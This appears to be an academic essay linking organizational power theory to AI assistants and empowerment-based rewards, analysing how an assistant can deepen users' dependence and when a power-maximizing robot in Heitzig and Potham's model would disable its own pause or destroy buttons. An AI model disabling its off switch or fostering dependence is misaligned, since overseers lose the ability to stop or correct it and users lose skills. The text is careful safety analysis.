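Much of the early evidence concerns whole industries, while the theory is about organizations. Davis and Cobb consider this a serious weakness because a pattern that holds across groups can disappear or reverse among their members. Their classic example is a 1950 paper on literacy in the United States, which found that states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. Similarly, two industries may trade heavily and have many mergers between them even if the firms that merged did not depend on each other.

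Pfeffer and Salancik reported how often competitors shared directors in more and less concentrated industries, even though American law had banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914. Davis and Cobb suspect that the industry categories were too broad. The official category for chemicals, for instance, included the drug company Merck, the cosmetics company Avon and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams.

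*How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?*, a textbook chapter, describes Sydney Finkelstein's 1997 replication of the merger studies, which used better measures and covered a longer period. He too found that firms tended to buy into industries that constrained them, but the effect was weaker when he defined the industries more finely. If the theory held for individual firms, one might expect finer categories to make the pattern clearer. Some of the same caution probably applies to Casciaro and Piskorski's results, since they also concern mergers across industries.

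The theory's popularity is not much help in judging it. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) examined every article that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011. The vast majority cited it ceremonially, to acknowledge power or the environment. Wry and colleagues still judge that hypotheses drawn from the theory have largely held up in tests.

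A power advantage may not benefit the party that has it. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied two American carmakers' relations with their suppliers and found, contrary to their hypothesis, that the carmakers did worse where they had the advantage. A supplier's advantage had no detectable effect on the carmaker's results, but high joint dependence improved them, partly because the two firms worked together more and exchanged better information.

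Piskorski and Casciaro suggest a reason, which they support with data on profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992. Imbalance raises doubts about fairness, so the two sides deal with each other less and create less to divide. The damage grows as mutual dependence increases. Suppose two equal partners produce a gain of 100 and take 50 each. If one becomes strong enough to take 70%, but the gain shrinks to 60, that partner gets only 42.

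A company that relies heavily on one supplier may do well, provided the supplier also relies heavily on it. An individual customer of a very large supplier can't count on the supplier relying heavily on them in return.

### Power at the bottom of the hierarchy

Employees depend on their employer for a wage, but they can also have power over their superiors. In 1962, the year of Emerson's paper, the sociologist David Mechanic asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates often have a good deal of power despite their low formal rank. He argued that power comes from access to, and control over, persons, information and "instrumentalities", meaning equipment, money and other facilities. A secretary may decide which callers get through to the director, know which version of a form the finance office will accept, and keep the key to the supply room.

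Much of Mechanic's argument follows from the fact that senior people cannot do everything. He drew on Thomas Scheff's research in a state mental hospital, where ward physicians stayed only a short time and had a lot of administrative work but little interest in it. The attendants took over some of the physicians' official duties, including paperwork. In return, the physicians gave them more say in decisions about patients.

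This bargain didn't have to be written down because the attendants could enforce it. If a physician broke it, they could withhold information about the patients, leave him to do his own paperwork and stop shielding him from a ward full of people who wanted his attention. Attendants who opposed a planned reform of the hospital used this power to help defeat it.

The physicians lost power to the attendants by handing over work they found tedious, not through a contest for control of the ward. Each task they handed over made the attendants' next request harder to refuse. Mechanic generalized that when senior people lack the time or interest to do part of their job, subordinates are likely to gain power by doing it. He expected subordinates to gain more power if they had been in the organization for a long time, held a central position, and were hard to replace.

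Mechanic's paper shows how a subordinate might acquire such power just by being helpful, but not how common that power is, because he was proposing hypotheses and illustrating them with other people's case studies. An AI assistant that takes over the tedious parts of people's work would be in a similar position to the attendants, although its provider would normally decide whether to withhold its help.

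### The only people who could repair the machines

The sociologist Michel Crozier described a more deliberate case in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). He studied the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, where impersonal rules settled almost everything people might have argued about, including job assignments and the order of promotion, but could not determine when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take.

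When a machine broke down, the production workers might have to work harder afterward to make up the lost time, or move to another post if it stayed out of action for long. They were not allowed to repair it themselves, and their supervisors did not understand the machines well enough to tell whether a repair should take an hour or a day. Only the maintenance workers could fix the machine, so everyone else on the shop floor had to stay on good terms with them, even though the maintenance workers had no official authority over production.

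Maintenance workers protected this position. They treated repair as a craft that newcomers had to learn by watching and listening, and they ignored the official plans and maintenance instructions, which had disappeared from the factories. They adjusted each machine differently, so only they knew its settings. They did not explain repairs to production workers, because a worker who understood one repair might try the next one alone.

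The repairs met Pfeffer and Salancik's three tests: they were critical, a single small group controlled them, and its members had wide discretion over when and how well to do them. Hiding the instructions ensured that nobody else could do the repairs, but did not make them better or faster.

Crozier saw why experts might be tempted to behave like this. Someone who solves a new problem gains power, but loses it once the solution becomes a set of instructions that others can follow. Experts who explain things well therefore tend to make themselves less necessary, which they can avoid by keeping what they know to themselves.

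The tobacco factories were unusually favorable to this kind of power. The workers had secure jobs, and promotion by seniority gave them little reason to compete with one another. A private company might have dismissed a mechanic who lost the manuals, or hired another from outside. The rules also limited what the maintenance workers could gain, because they could not use a broken machine to get a higher grade. The case shows that people can make themselves indispensable and remain so, but it is weaker evidence about how often they succeed.

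### Strategic contingencies

In 1971, David Hickson, Bob Hinings and their colleagues turned observations like Crozier's into a general theory. They asked why some departments in an organization have more power than others that are officially their equals, and gave three conditions to explain the difference.

The most distinctive is coping with uncertainty. A department gains power by dealing with it so that other departments don't have to. Just facing uncertainty is not enough, since the department may be overwhelmed. A brewery's marketing department, for instance, might sign long-term contracts that stop sales from fluctuating, forecast the fluctuations so that production can prepare, or respond to a sudden drop with a successful promotion.

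Centrality, the next condition, depends on how many other departments a department's work connects with and on how quickly and severely the organization would suffer if that work stopped. The payroll office deals with every department in the brewery, but if the office closed, the brewery would still produce beer for a while. If the bottling line stopped, the brewery would have nothing to ship that afternoon.

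The remaining condition is low substitutability, which means neither another department nor an outside firm could easily do the work. This is close to Emerson's idea of having few alternatives. Hickson and his colleagues added that writing down a procedure for coping with a problem makes a department easier to replace, which fits with what happened to the manuals in Crozier's factories.

Hinings and his colleagues tested the theory in 1974 on 28 departments in seven manufacturing organizations, most of them breweries. Coping with uncertainty was most strongly related to power, but the most powerful departments generally scored high on the other conditions too. Nienhüser lists two later studies, from 1982 and 1989, as further confirmation.

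The sample of twenty-eight departments is small, and a comparison at one point in time cannot show the direction of influence. A department that already has power may be able to claim the most important problems and keep rivals away from them. Research that follows people over time helps somewhat. Nienhüser describes a 1990 study by Marlene Burkhardt and Daniel Brass, who surveyed 81 people in one company four times around the introduction of a new technology. Early adopters became more central in the company's network, gave more advice and gained power.

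Organizations can depend on subordinates for money as well as for skills. Salancik and Pfeffer found in 1974 that university departments that brought in more of the resources their university needed also received more from its internal budget, so the university was in effect paying to keep the resources it depended on.

Such power may last longer than the need that created it. Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, argue that once power becomes part of an organization's formal arrangements, it tends to insulate the organization from reality. For example, a legal department that gained power during a wave of lawsuits may come to control which risks the directors hear about, and it has little reason to tell them that the lawsuits have stopped. Nienhüser cites a study of 67 companies over 22 years in which poor results made senior managers more likely to lose their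 jobs, but powerful managers were better able to keep theirs.

### Two routes to becoming indispensable

People can become indispensable by doing the work better or by making others less able to do it. Suppose a secretary's help is worth 10 to a manager whose best alternative is worth 7, the same values as in the earlier example of the user and the assistant. The manager's dependence is then 3. If the secretary improves and the help becomes worth 15, dependence rises to 8. It also rises to 8 if the help stays at 10 but the secretary lets the files become so confusing that no one else can understand them, which reduces the manager's best alternative to 2.

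The secretary gains the same power in both cases under Emerson's equation. Hickson's theory doesn't distinguish them either, because it counts a department as hard to replace whether its skills are rare or it has hidden the manual. But the manager gains 5 from the better work and nothing from the muddled files, which also make any day the secretary is away much worse.

Few of the real cases are pure examples of either route.

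| Case | What made the work valuable | Why others could not easily do it |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters of a new technology | They learned to use it and could advise others | Their colleagues had not learned it yet |
| University departments | They brought in resources the university needed | Other departments brought in less |
| Hospital attendants | They did the paperwork and dealt with the patients | The physicians had given up doing it, and the attendants could withhold information |
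| Maintenance workers | They repaired machines that production relied on | They kept the settings secret and explained nothing |

The early adopters and the university departments fairly clearly gained power by doing the work better. They provided something valuable, and there is no sign that they reduced anyone else's ability to provide it. The maintenance workers' power also began with a useful skill, repairing the machines, but they kept it by preventing others from learning how.

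Companies also do this to one another. Nienhüser describes a study of patent court cases in which Richard Dunford found that companies bought up inventions they did not always fully use. They also patented the technologies around their own machines so that nobody could build similar ones. Even if the owner leaves an invention idle, rivals still cannot use it, and customers have fewer suppliers to choose from.

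The hospital is the hardest case to classify and probably the most relevant to AI assistants. At first, the physicians became less able to run the ward because they no longer ran it, not because the attendants did anything to make them less capable. Each new physician arrived at a ward where the attendants already did the work. The attendants started withholding information a physician needed only when he broke the bargain. By then, their help had already made his best alternative to relying on them worse, whether or not they intended it to.

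The two routes also differ in how badly off the dependent party can end up. In both versions of the example, the secretary can impose demands worth up to 8 before the manager would rather do without the secretary. A manager who gives in to all of them ends up with 7 in the version with better work, which is what the manager could have achieved alone from the start, and with 2 in the version with muddled files. Someone who becomes indispensable only by doing better work can therefore take back no more than the benefit they provided. If the other person's own ability has declined in the meantime, the demands can leave that person with less than they could once achieve alone.

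## Why an assistant can score well while dependence grows

A secretary can become just as hard to replace by letting the files get into a muddle as by doing better work. An AI assistant could become indispensable in either way, and which one its training encourages depends on what the company scores. Some researchers score how much control a person has over what happens, rather than whether the person approves of the answers, which requires a way to quantify control.

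### Control measured in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a number and called it empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, quote their description of it as "how much control or influence" an agent has. The idea comes from information theory, where the capacity of a channel is the most information, in bits, that a sender can get through it. Here the channel's input is the person's actions, and its output is the later state of the world.

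Suppose a person has two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off. If the person chooses between them by tossing a coin, someone who can't see the toss has no idea whether the lamp will be on, and this amount of uncertainty is 1 bit. Finding out which button the person pressed removes all of it, so the press carries 1 bit of information about the lamp. With A for the action and S for the later state, the general formula is

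I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the state and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

I(A; S) depends on how the person behaves. If the person always presses "on", the lamp's state is certain and I(A; S) is 0, although the person could still turn it off. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore defined empowerment as the highest value of I(A; S) over all possible ways of mixing the actions. It measures only potential influence, so an agent can work it out without acting, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*. Emerson's power is a potential in much the same sense.

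If both buttons turn the lamp on, the person's empowerment is 0. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the agent in this case as having no control, because every action leads to the same next state. If each button works nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite, empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the lamp goes on or off at random whichever button the person presses, empowerment is again 0, even though the lamp is on half the time.

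When each action has only one possible result, the calculation is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Three lamps with working switches can end up in 8 arrangements, or 3 bits.

### From a measure to a reward

An assistant that knows what somebody wants can simply help with it, but it may guess wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed increasing the person's control instead, so that the person can reach whatever the goal happens to be. They gave their assistant the reward

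R = R(original) + c × E(human)

where the original reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, E(human) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c sets how much it counts.

The first test used a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal, treating every square as a candidate, got the person there in 50% of trials. It sometimes pushed a block onto the goal square, and the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial. A goal-inferring assistant with only two candidate goals, one of them correct, also succeeded every time and needed fewer steps, so empowerment is mainly useful when the goal is hard to guess.

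Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. True empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so Du and colleagues used the spread of the craft's final positions in ten random simulated flights. People landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot rewarded for this spread, and 17% with one trained without that reward. When Du and colleagues made c too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept many landing places open but prevented the pilot from using any of them.

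In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) changed the measure. They calculated the information between the person's actions and later states from how the person and the assistant actually behave, rather than from the best possible mix of actions. They called this effective empowerment, and it can be estimated from experience in more complicated settings. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated human cook. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored about 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the method of Du and colleagues. In another kitchen the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

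People do not always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on vacation. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage the family from having a child for that reason.

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their assistant writes the predictable code because programmers have little influence while typing it. To decide where it should stop, they had a language model estimate the probability of each successive piece of an existing program. Suppose the first four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The combined probability is then 0.98 after one piece, 0.93 after two, 0.84 after three and 0.42 after four. With a cutoff of 0.8, roughly what the simulations used, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

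A language model playing the programmer solved, on average, nearly three times as many problems with this assistant as with one trained on stretches chosen regardless of predictability. The 18 people in the human study accepted 8.08% of this assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

These experiments differ in how much of the help lasts after the assistant leaves, but the rewards don't reflect this difference. On the grid, a block that the assistant has moved stays moved, and the person can walk on alone. The copilot's steadying effect ends when the copilot is turned off. Code is somewhere in between, because the finished program remains but the programmer has to start the next one from scratch.

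The studies with people couldn't reveal the difference either. The pilots practiced alone before they flew with a copilot, and the programmers worked alone for 25 minutes before they tried either assistant, but neither study reports how people did alone afterward.

When Ellis and colleagues discuss power as a risk, they mean an assistant trained to increase its own control, and they think a method focused on the human avoids this. But it doesn't avoid power in Emerson's sense. Their assistant takes over the predictable part of programming, which is similar to the paperwork that the hospital attendants took over from the physicians.

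### Counting the goals a person can reach

Channel capacity leaves out what people might care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a board of seven switches unrelated to any of them. One assistant makes the switches work but blocks the way to the goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 options per step and a channel capacity of 3 × log2 8 = 9 bits.

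Another assistant freezes the board and lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of three steps, or none at all. That makes 13 possible outcomes, and log2 13 is only about 3.7 bits. An assistant rewarded for channel capacity would therefore choose the useless board.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this problem by starting from goals. A goal, for them, is any condition of the world that a person might want to bring about. Their measure covers a wide range of goals and involves no guess about which of them the person actually has. It first assigns each goal g a number C(s, g), the person's capability to attain it from the present state s:

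C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds

C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C in the next state, if it does not

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so goals count for less the longer they take. If everything ends before the person reaches the goal, C is 0. C is therefore a discounted probability of success. With γ at 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.98, and a goal that the person has only a 50% chance of reaching in two steps, and otherwise never reaches, has a C of 0.49.

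The person's power, in bits, is then

I(s) = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals. If a person can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining whichever one it is, I is log2 k, apart from the discount.

The exponent ζ, which must be greater than 1, makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham favor ζ = 2. In their 2025 paper, they compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes give the person log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes, and the person can get each with probability ½. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so the person has log2(1) = 0 bits. Channel capacity would still be 1 bit, because the person chooses which coin to toss.

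The measure also allows for human error. A robot that maximized channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible, whereas Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop adding options once people were too likely to choose the wrong one. In one of their examples, a person gives mistaken orders 10% of the time, and the robot asks for confirmation once before acting.

This is a better account of power than channel capacity, but it has the same limitation for dependence. Heitzig and Potham calculate C on the assumption that the robot is present and behaves as it actually does. Their 2025 version assumes that people plan cautiously, as if the robot might do the worst thing its promises allow, which gives the robot a reason to make promises. But the power score still uses the probability of success given the robot's actual behavior.

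### Two futures with the same score

Suppose a shop owner can decide without an assistant whether to change prices, whether to reorder stock and whether to open on Sundays. Each yes-or-no decision doubles the number of possible outcomes, so the owner can secure any of 8 outcomes, or 3 bits. An assistant lets the owner also decide whether to sell online and whether to advertise in a second language, which raises the total to 32 outcomes, or 5 bits.

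Let x be the shop owner's unassisted power and y the owner's assisted power. The dependence gap is d = y − x, which is currently 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham also use the letters x and y in a result about when a robot would let people pause it.

The assistant might teach the owner to run the online store. Or the owner might forget how to order stock, and the part-time employee who could cover the shop on Sundays might find another job. In that case, the owner can change prices without the assistant but can't do much else. This makes no difference while the assistant is working, because the owner can still get more stock by asking it.

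| | Outcomes without the assistant | x | Outcomes with the assistant | y | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 3 bits | 32 | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| The owner learns a skill | 16 | 4 bits | 32 | 5 bits | 1 bit |
| Skills and other help lapse | 2 | 1 bit | 32 | 5 bits | 4 bits |

A score that depends only on y is 5 bits in both futures. Ignoring the discount, Heitzig and Potham's formula adds up a C of 1 for each of 32 goals, and log2 32 is 5. Effective empowerment would also be the same in both futures, since it measures the person's influence while the assistant is running.

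The gap corresponds closely to Emerson's dependence because it is also the most the provider could take through its demands before the owner did better by leaving. It is 1 bit in the future where the owner has learned a skill and 4 bits in the future where the owner's skills have lapsed. Because bits are logarithms, this means the owner can reach twice as many outcomes with the assistant as without it in the first future, and 16 times as many in the second.

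But the gap in bits doesn't measure how much people value what they would lose, which is part of what Emerson meant by dependence. Heitzig and Potham weight all goals equally, so advertising in a second language counts as much as keeping the shelves full. Someone with a 4-bit gap made up of trivial options may depend on the assistant less than someone with a 1-bit gap who would lose their livelihood.

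Monitoring a system after its release could also miss the change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using records of users' interactions with the system to estimate how much power they retain. Their method calculates a lower bound on how much the course of events reveals about a person's goal. It uses how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the possible goals a typical interaction satisfies, intended or not. If the shop owner always attains the intended outcome, and no other, out of 32 possible outcomes, the bound is log2 32 = 5 bits. It is 5 bits in both futures because the records come from a period when the assistant was working.

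When two futures get the same score, a very small difference in y is enough to decide between them. If the lessons slow the owner down for a few weeks, y is lower during those weeks and skipping the lessons scores higher.

Heitzig and Potham reasonably expect that their robot would still teach people useful skills, although they present this only as an intuition. Teaching raises the score if it increases what the person can do with the assistant. For example, a programmer who understands databases can probably get more out of a coding assistant than one who doesn't. The score fails to reward a lesson only when the assistant could have done the same thing anyway, which is likely to be true of more skills as assistants improve.

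### What happens to things outside the score

The example shows that x could fall without lowering the score, but not that x would fall. There is some evidence about how much control *other* people have, a different quantity that an assistant's reward left out.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated person on a 5-by-5 grid while a second, the bystander, pursued their own goals. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level alongside an assistant that acted at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant and its reward.

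The upper end of this range comes from assistants that tried to infer the user's goal. They reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96% of layouts, compared with 27% to 56% for assistants rewarded for the user's empowerment. The difference was greatest when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place (96% with goal inference, 27% with the empowerment reward). Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

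Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, boxes shut the bystander into a corner, and the assistant left the boxes there because the user never needed to go to that corner. In another, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and ended up staying on the goal. The reward gave the assistant no reason either to hinder the bystander or to avoid hindering it.

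Yang and colleagues count any decrease as harm, so these percentages measure how often the harm occurred, not how serious it was. Conflicts are probably more common in a tiny grid with few ways around an obstacle than they would be elsewhere. Still, the results make it hard to assume that something will stay the same just because the assistant wasn't rewarded for reducing it.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish between a state that is reachable and one that a person can reach through their own actions. In their example, a manager's AI scheduler keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms. A colleague may still get a room on days when the scheduler happens to release one, but can do little to make that happen. Effective empowerment would show this loss of control, while a measure based only on which outcomes are possible would not.

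But this distinction doesn't reveal the shop owner's dependence, because asking the assistant for something is also an action. As long as the assistant does what the owner asks, the owner's requests determine what happens, so the owner's effective empowerment is high. The measure doesn't record that nearly all of this influence passes through the assistant.

One remedy for the bystander's problem is to include the bystander in the score. When Yang and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where the original reward had done harm, with no significant effect in the rest. The user did less well as a result. Heitzig and Potham's full measure likewise combines everyone's power and gives the most weight to those who have the least. Neither approach addresses the dependence gap, because both combine people's *assisted*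 power.

### When the gap affects the score

The gap matters to the score as soon as the calculation includes times when the user has to manage without the assistant. Suppose the assistant is unavailable with probability δ. The user's average power is then

(1 − δ)y + δx = y − δd

so the score falls by the size of the gap multiplied by the chance of losing the assistant. If that chance is 10%, the shop owner's average is 4.9 bits in the future with the lesson and 4.6 in the future where skills lapse.

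Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure gives more weight to the bad times. With its parameters at their simplest values, it averages 2^(−I), where I is the number of bits the owner has, and converts the result back into bits. Since 2^(−I) is 1/32 when the owner has 5 bits and 1/2 when the owner has only 1, even a rare failure can greatly affect the average.

| Chance of being without the assistant | Plain average, skill learned | Plain average, skills lapsed | Heitzig and Potham's average, skill learned | Heitzig and Potham's average, skills lapsed |
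|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 4.99 | 4.96 | 4.99 | 4.80 |
| 10% | 4.90 | 4.60 | 4.86 | 3.68 |

A small chance of failure may still give the assistant too little incentive to choose the future with the lesson. With a plain average and a 1% chance of failure, it would give up only about 0.03 bits of the owner's assisted power for that future, which is less than one outcome out of 32. With a 10% chance, it would give up about a third of a bit.

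The harm also depends on the kind of failure. An outage that lasts an hour may do little harm, since the stock order can wait until the afternoon. If the provider closes the service or raises the price beyond what the owner can pay, the owner is left with x indefinitely. An assistant that turned against the owner could do more damage and leave the owner below x, because it might control the accounts and passwords the owner would need to work alone.

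The assistant's score therefore depends on which of these events its model of the future contains. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, which lead to wishful thinking. For example, a model trained on records of a reliable service would contain a few short outages, but perhaps no case in which the provider used its position to make demands.

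Power in Emerson's sense can stay latent, so the records can miss it, which is a serious gap. Each year of good treatment would lower a model's estimate of the risk, even if users were becoming more dependent. Heitzig and Potham suggest forcing the system to assume some chance of failure or corruption, which would keep δ above zero however good the record.

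## Dependence and the ability to switch an assistant off

An outage or a closure takes the assistant away from a user who wants to keep it, but the shop owner may instead want to switch it off, perhaps because it has started ordering the wrong stock. Heitzig and Potham ask whether a robot that maximizes human power would let a person switch it off. The answer depends partly on the dependence gap.

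### The pause button and the destroy button

Proposition 10 in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper concerns one person and one robot. The person has y bits of power while the robot runs and x bits while it doesn't. A pause button stops the robot until the person restarts it, and a destroy button stops it permanently. Only the person can press the buttons, but while the robot is running, it can disable both, enable only the pause button, or enable both.

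A working button adds to the person's power, because the person may care whether the robot runs. With the pause button, the person can choose between two conditions, which is worth 1 bit. With both buttons, the person can choose among four combinations, which is worth 2 bits.

| Robot's choice | Power while it runs | Power while on pause | Power after destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable both buttons | y | cannot happen | cannot happen |
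| Enable only pause | y + 1 | x + 1 | cannot happen |
| Enable both | y + 2 | x + 2 | x |

To decide about the pause button, the robot weighs the extra bit against the time the person will spend without its help. It assumes that at each later step the person will have it on pause with probability p. A pause can begin only at the next step, which the robot discounts by a factor γ, so time on pause gets a total weight of γp. If v is the value the robot assigns to a level of power, it compares

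v(y) with the button disabled, and

(1 − γp) × v(y + 1) + γp × v(x + 1) with the button enabled.

Suppose v rises by the same amount with every bit. Enabling the button then gains 1 bit all the time and loses d bits, the dependence gap, for a share γp of the time. The robot leaves the button enabled if the gain is larger, which is the paper's approximate condition:

pγd < 1

With a gap of 2 bits, the person could keep the robot paused about half the time before it disabled the button, and with a gap of 10 bits, only about a tenth of the time. Each pause reduces the person's power more when the gap is larger, so it takes less pausing to make the robot disable the button.

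Destruction costs the person the same d bits, but permanently. If q is the chance at each step that the person destroys the robot, the approximate condition for enabling both buttons instead of only pause is

qγ(1 + d(1 − γp)) < 1 − γ

q must be below about 0.001 when d is 10, γ is 0.99 and p is 0.05. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will disable the destroy button for most combinations of parameters. It will leave the pause button enabled unless p, q or the gap is too large.

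While the pause button works, x is part of the robot's score. Once the robot disables both buttons, x drops out of the score, and the robot has no reason in this model to preserve what the person can do without its help.

### Checking the threshold

The proof depends on a specific formula for v, and the one it uses doesn't match the rest of the paper. In the proof, a state in which the person has y bits has value −y^α, where α = −κ and κ = ξη. The parameter ξ sets the robot's aversion to inequality between people, and η sets its aversion to inequality between times. But the paper's general formula, applied to one person with y bits, gives −2^(−κy).

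The power law probably came from the earlier version of the paper. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham measured x and y in this example by an effective number of attainable goals. If that number is N, the person has log2 N bits, so −2^(−κ log2 N) equals −N^(−κ), and the power law is correct. The 2026 version measures x and y in bits but keeps the old formula.

With the general formula, the robot leaves the pause button enabled if

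(1 − γp) × 2^(−κ(y + 1)) + γp × 2^(−κ(x + 1)) < 2^(−κy)

The inequality points this way because the values are negative, so a smaller number here is a better result. Multiplying both sides by 2^(κ(y + 1)) gives

(1 − γp) + γp × 2^(κd) < 2^κ

and therefore

γp < (2^κ − 1) / (2^(κd) − 1)

As κ approaches 0, the right side approaches 1/d, which gives the paper's condition. For any fixed κ above 0, the right side falls exponentially as d grows. The table gives the largest γp at which the robot would leave the button enabled.

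| Dependence gap | Paper's approximation, 1/d | General formula, κ = 0.1 | General formula, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 bits | 50% | 48% | 33% |
| 4 bits | 25% | 22% | 6.7% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 7.2% | 0.1% |

The paper's example uses y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, the robot enables only the pause button if p is below about 1/11 and q is not negligible. Solving the pause comparison exactly with the power law and κ = 1 gives nearly the same limit on p, 0.092. With the general formula and κ = 1, the limit is about 0.001.

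This gap is larger than it looks because 100 and 90 are in bits, so the person can reach 1,024 times as many outcomes with the robot as without it. If 100 and 90 were numbers of outcomes, the gap would be only 0.15 bits and the robot would always leave the pause button enabled. It does so whenever the gap is 1 bit or less, because the button then adds at least as much power as a pause takes away.

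The size of the correction depends on κ, which the paper leaves open. A κ near zero keeps the result close to the published one but gives the robot very little aversion to inequality between people, between times, or both. At κ = 1, which corresponds to the average used earlier for the shop owner, a pause that loses 10 bits makes that step count 1,024 times as heavily against the robot's score. The limit for the destroy button also falls. If the gap is 10 bits and the person hardly ever pauses the robot, q must be below about 1 in 400,000, compared with 1 in 1,100 under the approximation.

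Even with the correction, a larger gap makes the robot more likely to disable the button, as Heitzig and Potham found. But for people with a gap of more than a few bits, the correction weakens their reassuring conclusion that the robot will usually allow pausing. For example, if the shop owner learned a new skill and the gap was 1 bit, the robot would never disable the pause button. If the owner's skills lapsed and the gap was 4 bits, then at κ = 1 the robot would disable the button once the owner was likely to use it in more than about one step in 15.

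### Planning for a breakdown

In this model, the person pauses the robot at random, never because it has gone wrong. The robot's calculation therefore includes the loss from a pause but not the harm a pause could prevent, so pausing looks worse than it often would be.

Appendix D of the 2026 paper describes two changes to the robot's model of the world that would include such failures. One adds a chance, at every step, that the robot will stop working and do nothing, temporarily or permanently. The other adds a chance that it will become permanently corrupted. From that point the sign of the power score changes, so the robot plans as if its later self would try to reduce people's power.

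Heitzig and Potham want the chance of a breakdown per step, δ, to be above 1 − γ, which is 1% when γ is 0.99. This level seems sensible. If breakdowns are permanent and δ is exactly 1%, the robot expects the person to spend about half of the discounted future without it. The person's unassisted power then matters about as much as their assisted power, which gives the robot a strong reason to teach the shop owner how to order stock.

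The change affects the pause button much less once a gap exists. If the breakdown is permanent and equally likely whether the robot is running or paused, it adds the same expected loss to both sides of the comparison, so the limit that applied to γp now applies to γ(1 − δ)p. With δ at 1%, the robot would accept only about 1% more pausing.

The remedy also protects the owner's unassisted power, x, without limiting assisted power, y, so an assistant can become hard to switch off just by doing better work. Suppose unassisted power stays at 4 bits while the assistant's improvement raises assisted power from 5 bits to 15. The owner has lost no skills, and the modeled breakdowns give the robot no reason to hold back its help. But the gap between assisted and unassisted power has grown from 1 bit to 11. At κ = 1, the robot would disable the pause button if the owner was likely to press it on more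 than about one step in 2,000.

Modeling corruption gives the robot a better reason to keep the button, since it could stop a harmful robot. But the model lets a running robot disable the button unless the person has just pressed it, and a corrupted robot would presumably do so. A button outside the robot's control would avoid this, but the designers would have to build it in separately from the reward. Neither change represents a provider that keeps the assistant working well and asks for more in return.

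### Whether resistance is always bad

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They argue that it would do so only when refusing increased total human power by their measure, and that the behavior is therefore not clearly undesirable.

This is a reasonable reply when stopping suddenly is dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous activities, gives the example of an escalator's emergency button. Anyone can press it without a reason, and the abrupt stop can injure riders. The study contrasts this with the sequenced shutdown of an industrial process plant. A robot halfway through lifting a patient should probably put the patient down before it obeys a pause.

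The argument depends mostly on the words "by their measure," though. People need a pause button most when the robot's model of the world is wrong, and that same model determines whether the button works. A robot that wrongly believed it was helping the shop owner would also overestimate what the owner would lose by pausing it.

Disabling the off switch can also remove the limit on power that Emerson's equation implies, because that limit assumes the user can leave. A user who can't stop the assistant could lose more than its help was worth.

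### When users opposed the withdrawal

Dependence can make a shutdown difficult even if the AI system does nothing to prevent it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that people may be tempted to keep enjoying a system's benefits instead of telling it to shut down. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o campaigned against its withdrawal.

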